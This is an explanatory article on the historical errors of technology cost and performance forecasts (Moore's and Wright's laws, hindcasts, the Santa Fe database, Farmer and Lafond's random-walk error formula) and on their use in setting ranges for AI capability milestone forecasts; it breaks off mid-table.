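# How far technology trend forecasts have missed, and whether those errors should set the width of AI milestone forecasts

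## Trend forecasts and their errors

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster calculates the average rate at which a technology's cost or performance has changed and carries that rate forward. Planners and investors use the method to estimate what solar panels will cost in ten years, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it to estimate when a computer system will first do a task that now requires a skilled person. The yearly record of a technology's unit cost or performance is called a performance curve.

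Extending a trend line is easier than deciding how far to trust it. Suppose a performance curve has climbed steadily for six years, and a forecaster extends it to find the year it will reach some level of interest. The range around that year could be six months either way, or five years. Statisticians have good reason to distrust the narrow range that a smooth curve seems to justify. The forecaster can instead collect similar forecasts from the past, measure how far they missed, and use those errors to set the width of the range.

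### Logarithmic scales and the generalised Moore's law

Suppose a measure doubles every year, with six yearly values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. On an ordinary axis, the first few points lie almost flat along the bottom and the last two rise steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the six points form a straight line. A constant exponential rate means that the logarithm changes by the same amount each year, which here is 0.69 in natural logarithms. The same applies to a cost that drops 10% a year, from $100 to $90, then $81, then $72.90. The fall in dollars shrinks each year, but the natural logarithm drops by 0.105 every time. Errors are also easier to compare on this scale, because a forecast of double the true value and a forecast of half the true value miss by the same distance.

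The best-known constant rate is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Other researchers then found roughly exponential improvement in hard drives, and later in products that have nothing to do with computing, mostly at much slower rates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write this generalised Moore's law as

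p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the unit cost in year t, p(0) is the cost at the start, and μ is the improvement rate, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. When costs fall, μ is negative. Solar modules are their showpiece. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330, which works out at roughly 13% a year over the whole period; since 1980 the pace has been nearer 10%.

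Not all technologies follow this pattern. The price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years with no long-term trend, and electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. Even computers depart from the formula over long periods because their rate of improvement has risen, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. A Moore's-law forecast is therefore a bet that a technology's cost or performance will keep changing at its past average exponential rate. The forecast horizon, written τ, is the number of years between making the forecast and the year it concerns.

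### The fitted line and the future value

An extended trend carries two uncertainties, and people often report one as if it were the other. The first is the position of the line, because six noisy points do not determine a slope exactly. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range for a number that is fixed but unknown. The second is the value the technology will reach in a later year, which will fall somewhat off the line even if the line is exactly right. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) uses the term prediction interval for a range that should contain such a future value with a stated probability.

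Suppose the invented doubling curve has some noise, so that its six yearly values typically miss the fitted line by about 10%, and the line is extended four years to a forecast of 512. A forecaster who looks only at the scatter of the points, and allows two standard deviations each way, would give a range of 420 to 625. The 95% confidence interval for the height of the line in that year is wider, about 330 to 800, because a small error in the slope grows with every year of extension. The 95% prediction interval adds the scatter to the uncertainty of the line and runs from about 300 to 870. With sixty years of data instead of six, the interval for the line would narrow to about 6% either way, but the prediction interval would still span some 20% or more on each side because the scatter would remain.

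Even the widest of those ranges assumes that a straight line is the right model and will remain so. It also bases the size of a normal miss on the fit residuals, the distances between the line and the points used to draw it. *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) compared such residuals with the same models' errors on later data and found the discrepancies "quite large and somewhat variable". *Confidence intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) had earlier checked intervals on the 1,001 time series of the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods. For the great majority of series, methods and horizons, the share of points outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during fitting but much higher during forecasting.

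Forecast errors tend to be larger than a model's fit suggests, partly because of how models are fitted and chosen. A fitting procedure picks the line closest to the points it has, so later points will on average lie farther away. Analysts also tend to try several models and keep the one that fits best, which makes the fit look better still. Chatfield gives the example of neural networks fitted to a standard set of airline data, whose one-step errors on new data were typically about twice as large as their errors on the data used for fitting. The ratio was higher for the more complicated networks, which had fitted better.

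The bigger problem is that the model may be wrong, or may stop being right. Chatfield describes a case from the statistician David Draper, who took ten econometric models that predicted the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 differed widely, and none of their prediction intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total uncertainty to what could happen if the chosen model were true, yet analysts normally report only that part.

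In 1972, according to Berkeley Lab, the US Department of the Interior forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, assuming that use would keep growing at the 3.6% a year of the previous two decades. Actual use was 105 exajoules, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly two. If the yearly figures had typically strayed from their trend by 3%, the regression formula would have given a 95% range of only about 12% either way around the forecast. The oil embargo came the year after publication and could not have been predicted from the two decades of smooth growth before it.

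### Taking the width from past errors

Some forecasters therefore skip the residuals and measure their own record. The cone on hurricane maps is the everyday case. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle that makes up the cone is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the Center's official forecast errors over a five-year sample. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles for a forecast 12 hours ahead and 200 for one five days ahead. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) has a comparable range around its growth projections, with a width that comes from the errors of private and government forecasts over the previous 20 years. (The Federal Reserve labels it a confidence interval; in Chatfield's terms it is a prediction interval.)

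Williams and Goodman published the general method in 1971. As Chatfield describes it, they fitted a forecasting method to the earlier part of a time series and predicted the later part. They then moved the dividing point forward by one observation, refitted and predicted again, repeating this through the series. For monthly counts of business telephone lines, the errors followed a lopsided distribution instead of a bell curve, so Williams and Goodman took the ends of their intervals directly from the collected errors. With 99 past errors at a given horizon, for example, a 90% interval runs from the new forecast plus the fifth lowest error to the new forecast plus the fifth highest. The method required heavy computing for the early 1970s, and few people adopted it. In 1998 Chatfield thought it was due for reassessment, although for simplicity he still generally preferred a theoretical formula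 where one existed.

Energy forecasting was a harder test of the idea, because its forecasts reach years or decades ahead. In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) gathered the errors of past forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. They found that the normal distribution gave badly wrong estimates of how often extreme errors occurred. They proposed a one-parameter model instead, for use in any field with a history of forecasts, but did not check whether its intervals contained the outcomes as often as they should.

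Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) identify and fill that gap in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. They took 18 quantities from the Annual Energy Outlook, the yearly projections of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), built ranges from the errors of the early outlooks, and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. A normal distribution with the same spread as the past errors outperformed the outlooks' own high and low scenarios on all 18. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 1994 finding about extremes, because the comparison was different. Unlike a list of some thirty past errors, a normal distribution allows for errors larger than any seen so far.

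In their test, past outlooks had also tended to be too high or too low on many quantities, but correcting the new forecasts for this bias made most of them worse. So the old errors were useful for setting the width of the forecast range but mostly useless for adjusting its centre. The EIA has since adopted the approach, and its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) lists the standard deviation of its past errors for every horizon from 0 to 15 years.

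### Hindcasts

Storm centres and energy agencies can look up forecasts that they really issued. For most technologies no such file exists, so researchers make the old forecasts now. A hindcast is a forecast made as if from a past date, with only the data up to then, and compared with what followed. An invented example:

- Known in 2005: the unit cost fell from $100 in 2000 to $59, or 10% a year.
- Forecast for 2008 at the same rate: $43.
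- Actual cost in 2008: $50, an error of ln(50/43) = 0.15, or about 16%.

Farmer and Lafond test a forecasting rule by pretending "to be at a given date in the past" and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Repeating this for every possible starting year and horizon produces many errors from one performance curve. They prefer this method to a measure of fit mainly because it tests whether the rule can predict and because it copies what a real forecaster would have to do.

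Lee and Scholtes (2013) prove in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that, given enough data, intervals built from past forecast errors contain future values as often as they should on average, whatever rule produced the forecasts. They consider a forecaster whose guesses are off by some average amount and vary around it. The forecaster's past errors then have a nonzero average and a larger spread than the natural variation of the thing being forecast. An interval built from those errors shifts to correct for the average error and widens to cover the extra spread.

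These intervals assume that the process behind the data is stationary, meaning roughly that its statistical properties do not change over time. A series with a trend can qualify once the analyst switches from levels to yearly changes. The energy outlooks did not meet this condition. If their errors had been stationary, correcting for past bias should have helped, and it did not. The intervals also reflect average conditions, so they do not narrow in calm periods or widen in turbulent ones. The method needs a lot of data as well. For forecasts up to ten steps ahead, Lee and Scholtes found it fairly robust with samples of more than 120 observations.

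### Short curves and AI milestones

To forecast an AI milestone, a forecaster chooses a measure of what AI models can do and a level of it that would matter, then extends the past trend to find when it reaches that level. A common measure is the METR time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The 2026 forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that started from a model with a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The post's author guessed 24, with a 20th percentile of about 15, because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend, and soon judged the guess too low. In a milestone forecast, which predicts the date for a chosen level instead of the level at a chosen date, progress faster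 than the trend makes the predicted date too late.

Curves of this kind are too short to supply much of a record of their own errors. If a forecasting rule needs w years of data, a record of n years yields n − τ − w + 1 hindcasts at horizon τ. For example, if three years are enough to set a rate, a six-year curve gives three hindcasts one year ahead, one hindcast three years ahead, and none beyond that. A range for a five-year forecast therefore has to be based on errors from other data.

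Records for older technologies are only slightly better. Those that Farmer and Lafond used often have only 15 or 20 points, far below the 120 that Lee and Scholtes had in mind. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled forecast errors from 53 technologies, most of them from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. To make the errors comparable, they divided each one by the technology's own volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in its logarithm. They then compared the pooled errors with a formula for how errors grow with the horizon. Pooling lets a forecaster use errors from older technologies to set the width of forecasts for a newer one. It requires a strong assumption, which Farmer and Lafond call their key one, that all technologies follow the same random process and differ only in their improvement rate and volatility. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological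 progress*, brings together a decade of such work at Oxford.

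## The database and the first test of forecasting rules

Researchers need many performance curves in the same format before they can pool forecast errors. Béla Nagy, then a postdoctoral fellow at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, built the best-known collection, the Performance Curve Database, with several collaborators and put it online. In the abstract of a talk about the database, Nagy argued that company strategies, industry roadmaps and government policies all depend on how accurately people can forecast what a technology will be able to do.

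The collaborators searched research articles, government reports and market research publications for cost records. Their main criterion was availability, so a technology is in the database largely because someone had already tabulated its costs. The collection was not designed to be a representative sample.

After adding a few series and removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies, 53 of which they used for their forecasts. Of the 66, 43 are chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium and magnesium. Another 10 are energy technologies, from wind turbines to crude oil. Hardware, consumer goods and food have four each, and genomics has one, the cost of DNA sequencing. Many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book.

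The technologies improved at very different rates. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year and the cost of a transistor by about 39%, while the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year over 79 years. Most of the chemicals improved by between 3% and 10% a year. The milk record is unusually long. The median series has 16 yearly values, and only eight of the 66 have more than 26.

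### Units that change in quality

A cost record is easiest to interpret when its unit stays the same. Electricity comes close, since a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any year, but spending to make power stations cleaner and safer has affected the price of electricity from coal and nuclear plants. The television record is much harder to interpret because it tracks the cost of a set, and sets improved dramatically.

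Statisticians can correct for quality with hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. This requires extra data on the features, and Farmer and Lafond judged the work prohibitive for so many technologies. Dropping every doubtful series would have left them with very little data. A few of their series also record prices instead of costs, so changes in profit margins add to the noise.

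They conclude that better data would very likely have produced better forecasts. That is a reasonable guess for irregular changes in quality, such as a new safety rule that raises costs in a single year, because these look like random shocks in the record. A steady improvement in quality is less of a problem. It makes the recorded improvement rate too slow, but extending that rate will still predict the recorded cost correctly. Farmer and Lafond also reran their analysis with parts of the data removed, and the basic results held.

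### Newer collections

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the Santa Fe site. Our World in Data hosts a public copy of the 66 series, *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*. It last updated that page in December 2023, but the data cover only 1929 to 2013.

Larger collections exist, but not all of them record costs. University College London's *PANTHEON_D2.2_Techno-economic Database* (2025) has cost, performance and production or capacity records for over 100 low-carbon technologies. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, but records adoption rather than cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* has the broadest coverage, but it estimates improvement rates from patent data and lacks the cost records that a hindcast needs.

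The closest thing to a successor is a resource that INET Oxford, the economics institute where Farmer and Lafond work, plans to create with Our World in Data. It will cover the energy transition and artificial intelligence, including how quickly AI capabilities improve.

### Six laws and one test

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the first large test on the Santa Fe data. It compared several proposed laws to find which best predicts the cost of a technology. The test included only series whose unit kept the same function throughout and that had at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost (or price) and production. This left 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. All costs were in inflation-adjusted dollars.

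Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on time alone. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aeroplane manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Goddard's law makes cost depend only on the current year's production, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. The other three candidates are variations and combinations of these.

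| Law | Logarithm of unit cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | a·t + b |
| Wright | a·log x + b |
| Lagged Wright | a·log(x − q) + b |
| Goddard | a·log q + b |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b |
| Nordhaus | a·t + c·log x + b |

Here t is the year, q is production in that year, x is cumulative production through that year, and a, b and c are constants to estimate from the data. So x − q is cumulative production through the previous year.

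Nagy and colleagues made hindcasts from every possible past year, each time fitting the laws to all the earlier data by ordinary least squares. This standard regression method chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. They measured each hindcast's error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, which gave several thousand errors for each law.

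The forecasts started from the fitted line, which may be some distance from the latest actual cost. Suppose a technology costs $100 this year, the fitted line passes through $80, and costs have been falling by 10% a year. Starting from the line gives a forecast of $72 for next year, while starting from the latest cost gives $90. If the cost does fall by 10%, the first forecast is too low by a factor of 1.25 and the second is exactly right. Nagy and colleagues considered starting from the latest cost but kept to the line because researchers had traditionally presented the laws that way and because it produced more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond later criticised the choice because it made short-term forecasts less accurate on average.

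### Modelling the square root of the error

Averaging each law's thousands of errors at each horizon and comparing the results would be unreliable, because the errors get larger and more variable as the horizon lengthens and are far from independent. If a shortage raises the price of a chemical in one year, every forecast of that year's price will be too low, whether it was made two years earlier or ten. The technologies also have records of different lengths, so the mix of technologies changes with the horizon.

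Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all the errors at once. They ignored the sign of each error and tried various powers of its size to find one that grew in a straight line with the horizon. The square root worked best. For a given law and technology, the model is

√|error| = (α + a) + (β + b)·τ + noise

where τ is the forecast horizon. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the law and are the same for every technology. The adjustments a and b (unrelated to the constants in the table) depend on the technology and are the same for every law. A technology with a positive b, for example, becomes harder to predict with distance at a faster rate than average.

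This is a mixed-effects model because it combines fixed quantities, α and β, with random ones, a and b. Estimating a and b separately for 62 technologies would require 124 parameters. The model instead treats each pair as a random draw from a two-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, which has only three parameters: the spread of a, the spread of b, and how closely they move together. The noise term allows scatter to increase with the expected error, and allows errors to be more alike when their starting years and target years are close together. The model has 16 parameters for five laws, compared with 620 if each technology and law had its own intercept and slope.

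This stage covers five laws because Nagy and colleagues had already dropped the sixth, Nordhaus's. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data, which they took as a sign of overfitting. The law includes both time and cumulative production, and a regression has trouble separating their effects because production grew at a fairly steady exponential rate in most of the records.

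For example, suppose the logarithm of cumulative production grows by 0.20 a year and the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10. The regression could attribute the whole fall to time, or it could attribute a fall of 0.30 a year to time and a rise of 0.20 a year to production, which fits the past equally well. If production growth then slows to 0.10, the second version predicts that costs will fall twice as fast as before, although slower production growth is no reason to expect this.

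### The ranking of the laws

Nagy and colleagues fitted the model to 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of the five remaining laws. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. All five were similar, with intercepts between 0.16 and 0.19 and slopes between 0.024 and 0.028.

Goddard's law had a significantly higher intercept than any of the others, so it was worse at short horizons. Cumulative production therefore seems to carry some information that a single year's production lacks, which is some evidence for learning by doing. SKC's slope was significantly steeper than those of Wright's, lagged Wright's and Goddard's laws, so SKC was worse at long horizons. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to its extra parameter. The slope for Moore's law was borderline significantly worse than the slope for Wright's.

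Wright's small lead over Moore's law is less useful to a forecaster than it appears. Wright's law gives the cost at a particular level of cumulative production, so forecasting the cost in a particular year requires forecasting production first. The hindcasts tested Wright's law without that step. The database was also poorly suited to comparing the two laws, because they make nearly the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did in almost every series. It had too few series in which production fell or its growth rate changed, where the forecasts would differ more.

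Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would fall further behind over longer periods. Part of their evidence comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a 2011 paper by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales. It covers six records of how cheaply or quickly people could store, transmit and process information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the researchers could reject a constant exponential rate, and the data were consistent with shrinking doubling times. Over 16 years, the median record length in Farmer and Lafond's collection, such slow acceleration could easily look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

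### The size of a typical miss

Nagy and colleagues summarise their result as an error that grows by about 2.5% a year. This means that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by 0.025 a year from an intercept of about 0.175, not that a ten-year forecast is off by 25%. To find the miss in ordinary terms, one has to square the root error and then undo the logarithm.

The base of the logarithm matters here, and the paper's equations don't specify it. It is 10, because a chart caption describes an error of 10 to the power of 0.5 as a forecast about three times the actual value. The paper's solar forecast is consistent with this. In base 10, its ranges imply an intercept of about 0.22 and a slope of about 0.03, both well within the normal range for the 62 technologies.

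| Forecast horizon | Root error | Error in base-10 logarithm | Typical miss factor | Limits across the five laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 10 years | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| 20 years | 0.68 | 0.46 | 2.9 | 2.6 to 3.7 |

If a ten-year forecast is $100, a typical miss means the actual cost is about $67 or $150. Assuming natural logarithms would give an error factor of only 1.2 at ten years and 1.6 at twenty.

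If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about half of them will be larger than the typical miss, and a 95% prediction interval has to be about 2.9 times as wide as that miss on the same scale. The interval would then extend by a factor of about 1.8 either way at five years, 3.3 at ten and 21 at twenty. Nagy and colleagues did not calculate such intervals or test whether they would contain 95% of outcomes.

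Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Each range shows the expected size of the error, so a cost outside it would be no great surprise. Nagy and colleagues warn that these ranges are not confidence limits, although a reader could easily mistake them for that.

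The twenty-year figures are also based on much less data than the five-year ones. A twenty-year hindcast needs a record of at least 23 years, including three to set the rate, and only 15 of the 66 series in Farmer and Lafond's collection are that long. At twenty years, the straight line in the model depends heavily on a few technologies, such as transistors, memory chips, aluminium and magnesium.

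### Differences between technologies

The size of the errors depended mostly on the technology, and the choice of law made little difference. Nagy and colleagues estimated that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Intercepts for individual technologies ranged from about 0.10 below the average to 0.17 above it, and slopes from 0.018 below to 0.015 above. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

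The differences become large over a long horizon. With an average intercept, the typical miss at twenty years is a factor of about 1.3 at the lowest slope and about 9 at the highest. A forecaster with a long record of one technology can estimate where it falls in this range. Someone with six years of data on a new technology mostly cannot, and has to allow for the chance that it is hard to forecast.

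### Treating technologies as draws from one family

Applying these errors to a technology outside the database requires assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of process with different parameters. Nagy and colleagues call this pooling assumption their key postulate. Under it, each technology is a random draw from a single family, so a forecaster can treat a new technology as another draw and use the 62 technologies in the database to estimate how much the family varies. The adjustments a and b in the error model express this assumption mathematically.

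They support it partly by arguing that information technology is less unusual than people think. In the Santa Fe data, beer production and offshore gas pipelines also follow Moore's law, though at a slower rate, and information technologies follow the pattern that Wright found in aeroplanes. Bill Gates had suggested otherwise, that exponential improvement is rare and computers have given people the wrong idea about other industries. The error model also described the sample well. Only one of the 62 technologies fell outside the region where the fitted bell curve should contain 95% of them, when about three would be expected to by chance.

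This is decent evidence that one bell curve can describe these 62 technologies. It is weaker evidence that the same curve describes technologies outside the database, since the researchers included whatever records they could find. In Farmer and Lafond's closely related collection, nearly two-thirds of the series are chemicals, many of them from the same decades. A change in the price of oil or a boom in plastics would have affected many of these at once, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated technologies would.

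Farmer and Lafond keep the assumption but call the way Nagy and colleagues combined errors from different horizons ad hoc. The square root and the straight line fitted best, but they do not come from a theory of how costs change. The model therefore cannot explain why errors grow at the rate they do, or why they should grow faster for a volatile technology such as DNA sequencing than for milk. To answer those questions, Farmer and Lafond start with an explicit random process for costs and work out the errors it should produce.

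## A formula for how errors grow

A disturbance can push a technology's cost off its trend temporarily or permanently. A month-long factory strike raises the price of the factory's product only until the workers return, while a cheaper manufacturing process lowers the cost and keeps it lower. A forecaster who expects disturbances to fade will give a much narrower range for a distant year than one who expects them to last, even if both extend the same past rate. Farmer and Lafond built their formula on the assumption that disturbances last.

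### Temporary noise and lasting shocks

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost in year t. Most earlier work on Moore's law, including that of Nagy and colleagues, used a fixed trend line with noise around it:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here μ is the improvement rate and e(t) is the noise in year t, a random number that averages zero and has no connection with the noise in other years. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

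y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's logarithm is last year's, plus the improvement rate (the "drift"), plus a random shock n(t). Applying this rule year after year from the start gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

This is the same as the fixed line except for the last term, which is the sum of every shock so far instead of the noise of a single year. Each shock therefore affects every later year.

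Suppose a technology costs $100 and its cost normally falls by 10% a year. In the first year a shock leaves it at $108, which is 20% above the expected $90. A forecaster who believes in the fixed line thinks the shock is temporary and still expects $81 in the second year and $35 in the tenth. Under the random walk the shock is permanent, so both forecasts rise by 20%, to $97 and $42. Random walk forecasts therefore start at the latest actual cost, while a fitted trend line passes through the centre of the data and barely moves when one more point arrives (Nau 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*).

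The choice also determines whether the range widens with time. Assume for now that the forecaster knows μ exactly. A forecast from the fixed line misses only by the noise in the forecast year, so its range is as wide for next year as for twenty years from now. A forecast from the random walk misses by the sum of all the shocks between now and the forecast year, so its range widens the further ahead the forecast goes.

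The standard deviation measures the typical size of such a sum. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent quantities add, so if each shock has a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility, the sum of τ shocks has a variance of τK² and a standard deviation of K√τ. The standard deviation grows more slowly than τ because some of the shocks cancel out.

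Nau calls this the "square root of time" rule, under which a range for four steps ahead is twice as wide as a range for one step ahead. In one of his examples, daily changes in the dollar-euro exchange rate over ten years had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars. For a forecast twenty trading days ahead, the standard deviation is √20 times larger, or 0.035. From a rate of 1.418 in August 2009, that gives a 95% range of 1.350 to 1.486.

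For a technology with K = 0.15, or yearly noise of roughly 15%, the random walk's 95% range is a factor of 1.3 either way after one year, 1.9 after five and 3.7 after twenty. With noise of the same size around a fixed trend line, the factor is 1.3 at every horizon. According to *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a Southern Methodist University teaching note, most economists find the constant range too optimistic because, in their experience, far more than 5% of outcomes fall outside it.

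### Which model to believe

With enough data, the two kinds of series look different. The SMU note plots 100 simulated points of each, with the same slope. The points around the fixed line cross it constantly, while the random walk wanders off to one side and takes a long time to return. A record of 16 points is rarely enough to tell them apart. Farmer and Lafond consider most of their series much too short for the formal tests, called unit-root tests. They prefer the random walk largely because it makes better short-term forecasts.

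Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out the penalty for choosing wrongly. Their approximate formulas allow for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate the trend. Applied to a 16-year record, they give these increases in the average squared error:

| Mistake | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk used, fixed line true | ×1.6 | ×2.0 |
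| Fixed line used, random walk true | ×3.2 | ×1.3 |

The random walk is the safer model for the width of a forecast, though neither model is safer for the central forecast at every horizon. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 steps with average growth of 2.5% a step and fitted straight lines to them. The usual regression formula put the standard error of the slope at about 0.04 percentage points, but the slopes varied by about 0.51, twelve times as much, so a forecaster who wrongly uses the line will be overconfident. When they made the opposite mistake and fitted a random walk to data from a fixed line, the formula overstated the uncertainty of the growth rate about tenfold, which would make a forecaster too cautious.

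Real data can fall between the fixed line and the random walk. Clements and Hendry also forecast British national income over the last 25, 50, 75 and 100 years of a record that ended in 1993. The fixed line's ranges were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts over 25 and 50 years, and the line did better over 75 and 100. This is only one series, and not a technology, but it is a reason to expect that some disturbances in long records fade.

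### Accumulated shocks and a wrong rate

In practice the forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the estimation window, the last m yearly changes. The estimate, written μ̂, is the average of those changes. Adding up yearly changes cancels everything in between, so the average depends only on the two ends of the window:

μ̂ = (latest y − y from m years earlier) / m

If the logarithm of cost went from 4.6 to 4.1 over five years, μ̂ is −0.10, whatever happened in between. This makes the estimate simple but sensitive to an unusual first or last year. Nau notes that the growth rate of share prices likewise depends heavily on the chosen starting date.

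The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the true future value leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + sum of the next τ shocks

The sum of shocks has a variance of τK², as before. The other term is the error in the improvement rate, which adds the same amount to the forecast error every year and so grows in proportion to the horizon. If the true rate is −0.10 and the estimate is −0.12, the forecast will be 0.02 too low after one year and 0.20 too low after ten.

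The estimate μ̂ differs from μ by the average of m shocks. The sum of m shocks has a variance of mK², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so the average has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the variance of that term is τ²K²/m.

The shocks in the estimation window lie in the past and the accumulating shocks lie in the future, so the two terms are independent and their variances add:

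variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, so if a forecaster uses ten years of changes to forecast ten years ahead, the wrong rate and new shocks contribute equally to the error. At shorter horizons the shocks contribute more and the error grows roughly with the square root of time, while at longer horizons the wrong rate contributes more and the error grows almost in a straight line. The table gives the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of K.

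| Forecast horizon | Rate known exactly | m = 33 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

Farmer and Lafond credit the variance formula to the econometrician Michael Sampson. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that when a forecaster has to estimate the parameters, the variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon for both the fixed line and the random walk. For realistic records, though, the fixed line's error grows far more slowly. With 33 years of data and a horizon of 17 years, Clements and Hendry's formula for the fixed line gives an error of 1.2 times the noise around the line, while the random walk gives 5.1 times the volatility.

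According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the random walk with drift is one of a few simple cases with an exact formula that covers both random errors and uncertainty in the estimated parameters. The formula does not cover a wrong choice of model or a change in the process, so a forecaster should expect an error of K²(τ + τ²/m) if the random walk is the right model and its improvement rate never changes.

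### Estimating the volatility

K is also unknown, so the forecaster estimates it from the same m changes. The forecaster subtracts the average change from each one, squares the differences, adds up the squares and divides by m − 1. The square root of the result is the estimate K̂. The divisor is m − 1 because the differences always add up to zero, so any m − 1 of them determine the last one.

K̂ can be badly wrong when the window is short. If m is 5 and the shocks follow a normal distribution, K̂ is less than half the true K about 9% of the time, because the five years happened to be quiet. K̂ also depends on which years the window covers. When Nau limited the exchange-rate data to 2008 onwards, a period that included the financial crisis, the four-week range widened from 1.350–1.486 to 1.306–1.530.

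Dividing a forecast error by K̂ gives the normalised error. If the forecaster knew K and divided by that instead, the result would follow a normal distribution. Because K̂ is sometimes much too small, the normalised error takes extreme values more often and follows a Student t distribution. The shape of that distribution depends on its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind K̂, which here is m − 1.

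For m = 33 the difference from a normal distribution is small: a 95% range extends 2.04 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. For m = 5 it extends 2.78. Values more than three standard errors from zero have a probability of 0.3% under the normal distribution and 4% under the Student t with four degrees of freedom. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared normalised error includes the same effect as an extra factor:

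average of (error / K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor is 1.07 for m = 33 and 2 for m = 5. It has no finite value for m = 3, because with two degrees of freedom extreme errors are so frequent that the average squared error is infinite. So the shortest usable window is four changes, or five years of data.

For the first section's invented doubling curve, a fixed line gave a 95% range of about 300 to 870 four years ahead. If the curve is instead a random walk with an estimated volatility of 0.10, the range is about 240 to 1,080. Ten years ahead, the range extends a factor of 2.4 above and below the central forecast for the line, and a factor of 4.6 for the random walk.

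This assumes that the shocks are normally distributed, and in some fields they clearly are not. In Nau's data, monthly changes in the S&P 500 share index have a standard deviation of 4.2%, but the index fell 24.5% in October 1987, more than five standard deviations. Sums of many shocks are closer to normal than single shocks, so a few extreme years matter most for forecasts one or two years ahead.

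### One curve for all technologies

Dividing by volatility makes errors for milk and for transistors comparable, but only at the same horizon, since errors are larger at ten years than at one. Dividing by √(τ + τ²/m) as well removes that difference too:

rescaled error = error / (K̂ × √(τ + τ²/m))

The table shows forecasts that miss by one standard deviation, using m = 5 and the volatilities that Farmer and Lafond estimated from the full records.

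| | Error in logarithm | As a factor | Divided by K | Divided also by √(τ + τ²/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (K = 0.02), 1 year | 0.022 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1 |
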